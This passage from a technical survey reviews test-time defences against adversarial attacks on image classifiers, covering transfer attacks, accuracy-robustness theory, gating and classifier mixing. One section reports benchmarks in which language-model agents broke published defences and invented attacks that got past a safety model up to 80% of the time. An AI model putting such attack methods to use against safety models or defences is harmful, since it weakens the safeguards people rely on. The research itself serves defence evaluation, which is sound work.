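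A majority vote still helps with pictures that a single run usually classifies correctly. If a single run is wrong 30% of the time, a vote over 50 independent runs is wrong about 0.1% of the time, and an attacker who tries ten times has only about a 1% chance of success. But if a single run is wrong 60% of the time, the vote is wrong about 90% of the time, so voting makes attacks that usually succeed more reliable.

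Fixing the random numbers might make the defence easier to attack, because the attacker can then learn them. The paper found almost no such effect for smoothing with five or more noisy copies, or for a purifier based on an energy model. DiffPure's accuracy under PGD fell from 88% with fresh noise to 67% with one fixed noise pattern, but was 83% when the defence alternated between two patterns, and three patterns worked as well as fresh noise. The paper concludes that most of the robustness comes from the denoising. But 88% is more than twice what Du and colleagues later measured with exact gradients, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much the noise matters under a strong attack.

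Fixed noise also invalidates randomised smoothing's certificate, which depends on fresh draws. And it stops only identical resubmissions, so an attacker can still submit ten slightly different perturbations.

*Dashed Line Defense* rejects a random version of its method for a similar reason. The defence protects an online classifier by making the loss that an attacker infers from the classifier's scores sometimes too high and sometimes too low. If the choice between the two were random, an attacker could repeat a query until both values appeared. The paper says this would take five queries on average with equal odds, though for independent draws the average works out at three.

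*PurSAMERE* (2026) also tests its purifier as a deterministic defence, against an attacker who knows even the random number generator. It reports 69.1% robust accuracy under a 20-step attack, compared with 39.2% for the best earlier purifier. Because the defence is deterministic, lucky random draws cannot explain the result. But the attack approximates gradients with BPDA, which in one setting had made another purifier, GDMP, look more than ten times as robust as it was. A more accurate gradient could therefore lower the 69.1% figure substantially.

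A deterministic defence also allows a kind of brute-force check. The tester picks between one and six directions, tries a grid of points along them near the original picture, and runs PGD restricted to the same directions. If the grid finds adversarial examples that PGD misses, the defence is probably hiding its gradients. The 2023 paper tried this on k-Winners-Take-All, a defence that keeps only the largest activations in each layer and so makes the gradient useless:

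| Share of vulnerable pictures found | Grid | PGD, one run | PGD, 20 restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended network | 98% | 92% | 100% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 95% | 63% | 91% |

(A picture counts as vulnerable if any of the search methods found an adversarial example for it.)

### Defences that use other inputs

If a defence uses other pictures, the tester has to decide which of them the attacker can see or change. Applied to the main kinds of defence, the rules that Croce and colleagues set for the attacker lead to different tests:

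| The defence uses | The attacker has | What stays private | How to attack it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise or transformations | Their distribution | The draws | Average gradients over new draws |
| A stock of other pictures | The pictures, or similar ones | Which pictures the defence picks | Average over pictures from the same source |
| A batch of test pictures | One picture in the batch, or all of them | Random numbers in the update, and perhaps other users' pictures | Average over practice batches, or simulate the update |
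| A generative model or class statistics | All the parameters | Any fresh noise | Compute gradients through the whole defence |

An attacker rarely needs the exact pictures in the defender's stock, so keeping them secret usually adds little protection, even though they are easy to replace and might be hard to extract through queries. The attack on mixup inference drew new clean pictures at every step and still removed nearly all of the apparent gain.

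How to test a batch defence depends on who supplies the rest of the batch. An attacker who controls only one picture can treat the others as random and average over practice batches. If the attacker controls the whole batch, they can choose all the perturbations together, as in the Greedy Model Space Attack. A tester should also measure accuracy on clean pictures that share a batch with adversarial ones.

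### Automating the attack

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences. For *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether language-model agents could carry out such attacks. They searched more than 600,000 papers for defences with public code and managed to run 51 implementations from 46 papers. They added 24 defences that two researchers had rewritten in short, simple code as teaching exercises.

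Each agent received a defence's code, 1,000 pictures and a budget, and had to return perturbed pictures. A defence counted as broken if its accuracy on them fell below half its clean accuracy. A later version of the work (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) added results for Claude Opus 4 and an ensemble of agents.

| Agent | Research defences broken | Simplified defences broken |
|---|---|---|
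| o1 | 6% | – |
| o3-mini | 6% | – |
| GPT-4o | 10% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13% | 75% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 30% | 79% |
| Best ensemble | 37% | 87% |

Agents built for general coding tasks had broken none of the research defences. The specialised agent did better because it divided the job into four stages. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 defences to run in a usable form, made 22 of them differentiable, carried out a successful single-step attack on 13 and broke 11 with PGD. In one case it invented a gradient for a step that had none, using the sum of the pixels. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, because the models kept calling functions that this version lacks. Many failures were therefore software problems that arose before the agent had begun to work out an attack.

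The test may overstate the agents' ability because some of the defences already had published attacks, which the models could have seen in training, though giving an agent the attack paper did not help much. The scoring rule probably understates it by more. With the anti-adversary layer, an adversarially trained network had about 88% clean accuracy and kept 63.7% robust accuracy. This defence would count as unbroken, even though the layer adds nothing to the static network. A perfect attacker would therefore score well below 100%, and the benchmark does not directly measure whether a test-time defence is worth having.

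No one seems to have published scores for models released in 2026. Current models would probably break many more of these defences, because they are much better at working with unfamiliar code, where the older agents most often got stuck. Agents can also invent attacks. *Claudini* gave Claude Code and Codex more than 30 existing attacks on language models and a fixed computing budget. The best attack they invented succeeded up to 80% of the time against a safety model, compared with less than 50% for existing methods.

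Tramèr and colleagues were right that no fixed procedure breaks every defence, but they thought only a person could tune an attack to each one. In the 2025 tests, an agent did this tuning by reading each defence's code and designing an attack to suit it, for between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence. Designers could now run such an agent on their own defence before publishing it, although if the agent failed to break it, that would be only weak evidence of robustness.

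### Attacks that transfer between defences

An attacker may not have to study each defence separately. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used PGD and EOT to compute perturbations against one diffusion purifier, then tried them on eight other purifiers, including a simple filter, JPEG compression and DiffPure. With a budget of 4/255, the perturbations succeeded 80.4% of the time on average, although the attacker could neither query the other purifiers nor use their gradients.

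Earlier transfer tests often used a perturbation budget of 16/255, which can degrade a picture so much that almost any classifier fails. Wang and colleagues used the smaller budget to avoid this, and counted only pictures that every system in the comparison had labelled correctly before the attack. Their result suggests that a defender gains little by keeping the purifier secret or switching between purifiers at random. However, the attacker needs a good substitute purifier, since perturbations computed on weak ones transferred poorly to diffusion models.

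Adversarially trained classifiers also share weaknesses. Attacks transferred better between two robust networks of different designs than between a robust and an ordinary network of the same design. When a test-time defence protects a robust network, the attacker's best substitutes for that network are therefore other robust networks. These shared weaknesses could undermine defences that retrain a network for every batch, because their advantage depends on the attacker not having the exact network.

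Wang and colleagues tested every purifier with the same classifier and let the attacker use it, so a defender with a private classifier might do better. They also did not test whether attacks transfer from one family of defences to another, such as from adversarially trained networks to purifiers.

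## 2018–2026: is the loss of clean accuracy avoidable?

Adversarial training and most test-time defences lower clean accuracy, and in 2018 several researchers began to suspect that gaining robustness always does. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet networks and found that the more accurate ones were easier to fool. On its fitted curve, the perturbation needed to fool a network with 80% accuracy is about a third as large as that needed for one with 60%. A better method might remove the conflict between accuracy and robustness if it comes from the way people train classifiers, but no defence can remove it if it lies in the data.

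### Data in which accuracy and robustness conflict

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a two-class problem in which no classifier can be both very accurate and very robust. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input has one strong feature and d weak ones:

x₁ = y with probability p, and −y otherwise,
x₂, …, x_{d+1} ∼ N(ηy, 1).

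With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the strong feature alone gives the right label 95% of the time. A single weak feature is almost useless, because its mean is only 0.03 from zero and its noise has a standard deviation of 1. But the average of all 10,000 weak features has the same mean and a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign is right more than 99% of the time. A classifier that is more than 95% accurate therefore has to rely on the weak features.

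An attacker with a budget of ε = 2η = 0.06 can subtract 0.06y from every weak feature. This moves the features' mean from ηy to −ηy, so they look exactly like the weak features of the other class.

The main step of the proof concerns inputs whose strong feature contradicts the weak ones. These make up 5% of clean inputs, and there the weak features are right. After the attack they make up 95% of inputs, and the weak features are wrong. The classifier cannot tell the two situations apart, so whenever it follows the weak features it is right on clean inputs and wrong on attacked ones. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can go against them in at most a fifth of these cases, because a fifth of 5% is 1%. Under attack it is then right on a fifth of 95%, which is 19%. In general, if clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ,

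robust accuracy ≤ δ · p/(1 − p).

A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% accuracy both with and without an attack. Robustness therefore lowers clean accuracy by nearly 5 points here, and more training data would not help.

The theorem also covers a classifier with a test-time defence, because the two together still map an input to a label. The attacker doesn't need to know the defence. Random noise does not help, and neither would a purifier, since the altered weak features look natural. However, the proof assumes that the classifier labels each input separately. A defence that processed a whole batch could detect that the two kinds of feature contradicted each other unusually often, and switch to the strong one. This would work unless the attacker altered fewer than about one input in twenty.

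Real networks show a similar pattern. On CIFAR-10, Tsipras and colleagues obtained 92.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training. Adversarial training reduced this to 89.6% with a budget of 2/255, 86.5% with 4/255 and 79.6% with 8/255. They accept that a classifier for these images may be both robust and accurate, as people seem to be. But networks may reach their high accuracy by using fragile features that people ignore, and would lose accuracy without them.

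### Natural error and boundary error

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, divide a classifier's errors under attack into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error.

Natural error is the share of clean inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but an attacker can push across the decision boundary within the attack budget. In the simplest example, the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the true label alternates between strips of width ε. The correct classifier has no natural error, but an attacker can always push an input into the next strip, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that gives every input the same label has a natural error of 50% and no boundary error, so its robust error is only 50%.

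Their training method, TRADES, has a separate term for each kind of error:

minimise over θ the average of [ L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over permitted δ of L(f(x), f(x + δ)) ].

The first term rewards correct labels. The second penalises any change in the scores within the budget, whether or not the label is correct. Raising the weight 1/λ moves the boundary away from the training pictures at the expense of natural error:

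| Weight 1/λ, ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, 20-step PGD | Boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% | 64.8% |
| 0.2 | 89.6% | 37.7% | 51.9% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% | 42.3% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% | 37.0% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% | 31.1% |

A test-time defence increases robust accuracy only if it lowers boundary error by more than it raises natural error. Under the adaptive attack, mixup inference lowered measured boundary error by 6.9 points but raised natural error by 5.5 points, so robust accuracy rose by 1.4 points. The anti-adversary layer does not move the boundary, so it changes neither error.

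### Are the classes far enough apart?

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argued that the conflict between the two does not come from the pictures. They measured the distance from each training picture to the nearest one in a different class as the largest difference in any colour value. On CIFAR-10 the smallest distance was 0.212, or about 54 brightness levels. An attacker who may change each picture by 8 levels can close only 16 of those 54 levels, even by changing both pictures. On SVHN the smallest distance was about 24 levels, after they removed three duplicate or very noisy pictures.

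Yang and colleagues proved that if any two classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier is perfectly accurate under every perturbation smaller than r. This classifier chooses the class nearest to the input, where a class is the set of all pictures that belong to it. An attacked picture is less than r from its own class, so it must be more than r from every other class, or the two classes would be less than 2r apart. The theorem does not apply to the problem of Tsipras and colleagues, in which the classes overlap. Yang and colleagues consider such overlap unrealistic for images.

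The measurements are weaker evidence that the classes are separate than they seem, because with thousands of features, noise alone puts almost any two inputs far apart. In a sample of 50,000 inputs from the problem of Tsipras and colleagues, with the numbers used above, every pair from opposite classes would almost certainly be more than 4 apart. The attacker's budget is only 0.06, yet accuracy and robustness still conflict. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem concerns all possible pictures while their measurements cover only a sample. People still recognise the attacked pictures, which is a better reason to believe that the classes are separate.

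Even then, the theorem does not give a defender a way to find the classifier, because its rule needs every possible picture of each class and the defender has only the training set. *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing* (Bai, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) reports that labelling CIFAR-10 pictures by their nearest training pictures gives only about 35% clean accuracy.

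Yang and colleagues' training results support their explanation more directly. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had 99.8% clean accuracy on training pictures and 83.5% on test pictures. Under a ten-step attack, these fell to about 93% and 44%, so much of the network's robustness did not carry over to new pictures. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, narrowed the gap. On SVHN, it raised an adversarially trained network's clean accuracy from 91.7% to 93.1% and its robust accuracy from 54.2% to 57.9%. On CIFAR-10, it improved the robustness of TRADES but not of ordinary adversarial training.

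If Yang and colleagues are right, a test-time defence need not lower clean accuracy, but it would have to supply information the classifier failed to learn. Their nearest-class rule is an extreme case of a global defence, and a perfect purifier would work similarly, by moving each input to the nearest natural picture. A defender can also use a generative model to make extra pictures for adversarial training, which gives a static network some of the same information without slowing down classification.

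### Comparing whole curves

The TRADES results also show why a single pair of clean and robust accuracy figures can mislead. The network trained with a weight of 1 has 87.0% clean and 44.7% robust accuracy. Suppose a test-time defence changes these to 85.2% and 47%, gaining 2.3 points of robust accuracy and losing 1.8 points of clean accuracy. Retraining with a weight of 2 would be better, because it gives 48.2% robust accuracy with the same clean accuracy as the defence.

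The amount of clean accuracy lost for each point of robust accuracy gained also changes along the curve. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 11 points of robust accuracy and loses less than 2 points of clean accuracy. Raising it from 4 to 5 adds only 0.4 points of robust accuracy and loses 1.2 points of clean accuracy. A defence that starts from a fragile network can therefore look much more efficient than one that starts from a robust network, even if it is no better.

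To compare defences fairly, a tester varies the strength of each one, such as the noise level σ in smoothing, and plots robust accuracy against clean accuracy, then does the same for static networks. The Pareto frontier consists of the settings for which no other setting is at least as good on both measures and better on one. One defence is better than another if its frontier is higher at the clean accuracy the user needs. If a full curve would take too much compute, the tester can tune every defence to the same clean accuracy, as Pang and colleagues did for mixup inference. In both cases the attack has to be adaptive at every setting.

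A frontier can also favour defences with more adjustable settings. A defence with two settings can be tested in many more configurations than a defence with one, and on a small test set some of them will score high by chance. Choosing the settings on one set of pictures and reporting results on another avoids this.

### Using the defence only when it seems necessary

The simplest way to reduce the loss is to leave most clean pictures alone. Suppose the static model has clean accuracy a, the defended model has clean accuracy b, and a gate sends a share q of clean pictures to the defence. If the gate flags pictures regardless of whether the models label them correctly, clean accuracy is

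(1 − q)a + qb = a − q(a − b).

For mixup inference, a = 89.7% and b = 84.2%. A gate that flags a tenth of clean pictures would give a clean accuracy of 89.7 − 0.1 × 5.5 = 89.15%, a loss of about half a point instead of 5.5.

Gates tend to flag unusual or difficult pictures, so a and b should be the accuracies on the flagged pictures alone. If these accuracies are 60% and 45%, the loss is 1.5 points. The gated version of mixup inference had lower clean accuracy than the version that blended every picture, which is impossible under the simple formula.

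As with the gated defences for CLIP, an attacker who avoids the flag faces only the static model. If that model has no robustness of its own, robust accuracy cannot exceed the share of pictures for which the attacker fails to avoid the flag.

A recent detector shows how hard it is to build a good gate. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) leave the classifier unchanged and train a copy of it to recover the true label from pictures that fool the original. At test time they flag a picture if the copy gives a low probability to the label the original predicted. The detector flagged only 5.6% of clean CIFAR-10 pictures, but about 57% of successful attacks at 8/255 got past it when the attacker targeted both networks. With an ℓ2 attack, which the detector had not been trained on, 96% got past. Each attack aimed at one wrong class chosen in advance, so an attacker who could try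 all nine would probably do better.

### Gating against attackers who can only send queries

A gate makes more sense against an attacker who cannot compute gradients. *Closing the Gap* (Zimmer, Andreina and colleagues, 2023) considers attackers who see only the predicted label. Such an attacker often starts from a picture of another class and blends it with the original to find the decision boundary. At the boundary the two leading classes have equal probabilities, so neither can exceed 50%. The defence therefore adds noise to the picture, crops it or compresses it only if the classifier's confidence is below a threshold. This disturbs the search near the boundary but leaves most ordinary pictures unchanged.

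They tested it on CIFAR-10 with PopSkipJump, an attack designed for random classifiers:

| Noise defence | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Weak noise, every picture | 94% | 53% |
| Weak noise, confidence below 97% | 94% | 62% |
| Stronger noise, every picture | 82% | 71% |
| Stronger noise, confidence below 80% | 94% | 59% |

At 94% clean accuracy, gating raised robust accuracy by up to 9 points. But each robust accuracy was measured on only 100 pictures, and there were many more settings to choose from for the gated defence, so luck may account for much of the gain. Other results suggest that the attacks were unreliable. With light JPEG compression on CIFAR-100, robust accuracy under the SurFree attack was 47%, 90%, 51% and 94% at four successive thresholds. On ImageNet, even the undefended network had 97% robust accuracy under the PopSkipJump attack.

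Trained defences did much better against PopSkipJump. At 91% clean accuracy, an adversarially trained network kept 83% accuracy under attack and gated cropping kept 43%, although gated JPEG compression did better against SurFree, with 84% to the network's 76%.

Zimmer and colleagues did not test an attacker with access to gradients, who does not need to stay near the decision boundary. Bai and colleagues found that after a PGD attack, an ordinary network's confidence in its wrong label exceeded its confidence in the runner-up by 0.998 on average, compared with 0.698 when it mislabelled a clean picture. A confidence gate would flag many of the mistakes on clean pictures and let nearly all of the attacked pictures through.

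### Mixing an accurate and a robust classifier

Instead of choosing one model for each picture, a defender can run two and combine their probabilities. Let g be an accurate but fragile network and h an adversarially trained one. Bai and colleagues give class i the score

(1 − α) gᵢ(x) + α hᵢ(x), with α between ½ and 1.

A fragile network can do only limited damage here, because none of its probabilities can exceed 1. In the worst case, an attacker makes g completely certain of a wrong class, which gives that class a lead of 1 − α. If h still prefers the true class by a margin m, it contributes αm in the other direction. The mixture therefore keeps the right label whenever

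m ≥ (1 − α)/α.

For α = 0.6 the required margin is about 0.67, and for α = 0.8 it is 0.25. If h keeps this margin for every perturbation within the attacker's budget, no attack on g can change the label, however well the attacker knows the defence.

The method improves clean accuracy because robust networks tend to be more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. For one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the median lead was 0.933 on attacked pictures that it labelled correctly and 0.378 on clean pictures that it got wrong. Suppose that, for a clean picture of a cat, the robust network h gives 50% to "dog" and 40% to "cat", while g gives 99% to "cat". With a weight of α = 0.6 on h, "cat" scores 0.64 and "dog" about 0.30. If an attacker makes g give 100% to "dog" while h gives 85% to "cat" and 10% to "dog", "cat" still wins by 0.51 to 0.46.

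In adaptive smoothing, the full method of Bai and colleagues, another network chooses α for each picture. An attacker can target this network too, so Bai and colleagues trained it on attacks designed to lower α and tested it with a version of AutoAttack designed to do the same.

*MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) removes the extra network. It fixes α, rounds the accurate network's probabilities to 1 for its chosen class and 0 for the rest, and reshapes the robust network's scores to widen the gap between confident and uncertain predictions. Choosing the three parameters of this reshaping takes seconds once the attacks on the robust network are complete. The rounding makes the mixture work like a gate. It uses the robust network's label if that label's reshaped probability exceeds that of the accurate network's choice by more than (1 − α)/α, and the accurate network's label otherwise.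 But this gate relies on a robust network, so an attacker has to lower that network's confidence as well as fool the accurate but fragile one.

| Budget 8/255 | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, robust | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust static network | 93.3% | 71.1% | 75.2% | 42.7% |
| Adaptive smoothing | 95.2% | 68.1% | 85.2% | 38.7% |
| MixedNUTS | 95.2% | 69.7% | 83.1% | 41.8% |

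(Some of these figures follow from the differences and error rates that the 2024 paper reports.)

On CIFAR-100, MixedNUTS gained 7.9 points of clean accuracy and lost 0.9 points of robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10 it gained 1.9 and lost 1.4, a much less clearly worthwhile trade. On ImageNet it reduced clean errors by 12% and increased errors under attack by 2.6%. All the robust figures come from the designers' own adaptive versions of AutoAttack, but the margin condition makes a collapse in robust accuracy unlikely, because the robustness comes from a network that is already robust.

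Bai and colleagues mixed an ordinary network with a TRADES network in varying proportions, and compared the resulting trade-off curve with that of TRADES networks trained with different weights on robustness. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, the mixtures were more robust at the same clean accuracy. A larger TRADES network, with as many parameters as the two mixed networks combined, did no better than the original TRADES network.

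In these tests the mixtures were slightly less robust than the robust network alone. But Bai and colleagues report that other researchers found a mixture more robust than that network against kinds of attack the network had not trained on. Mixing mainly recovers clean accuracy that adversarial training has lost, whereas most test-time defences try to add robustness and lose clean accuracy as a result. Mixing also needs an adversarially trained network to start with. It can add as little as 25% to the computation the robust network needs alone, while purifiers often multiply the computation many times over.

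### The static models to beat

In 2018, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Tsipras and colleagues had 79.6% clean accuracy and 41.9% robust accuracy at 8/255. The most robust model on the public leaderboard in Bunzel's 2026 study has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy, the latter measured with AutoAttack, a stronger test. Both accuracies have risen substantially, which fits the view that training methods cause much of the conflict between them. Some conflict remains, since Bunzel still measured an average loss of several points, and ordinary classifiers can reach about 98% on clean CIFAR-10 pictures.

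A test-time defence for CIFAR-10 therefore has to beat the leaderboard model on both clean and robust accuracy, or offer a combination of the two that static models do not. DiffPure, averaged over 50 purifications, has almost the same clean accuracy (93.3%) but only about 42% robust accuracy under exact gradients. MixedNUTS offers a different combination, with 1.6 points more clean accuracy than the leaderboard model and 5.6 points less robust accuracy. But it used an older robust network, and if mixing had the same effect on the newer one, it would reach about 95.5% clean and 74% robust accuracy.
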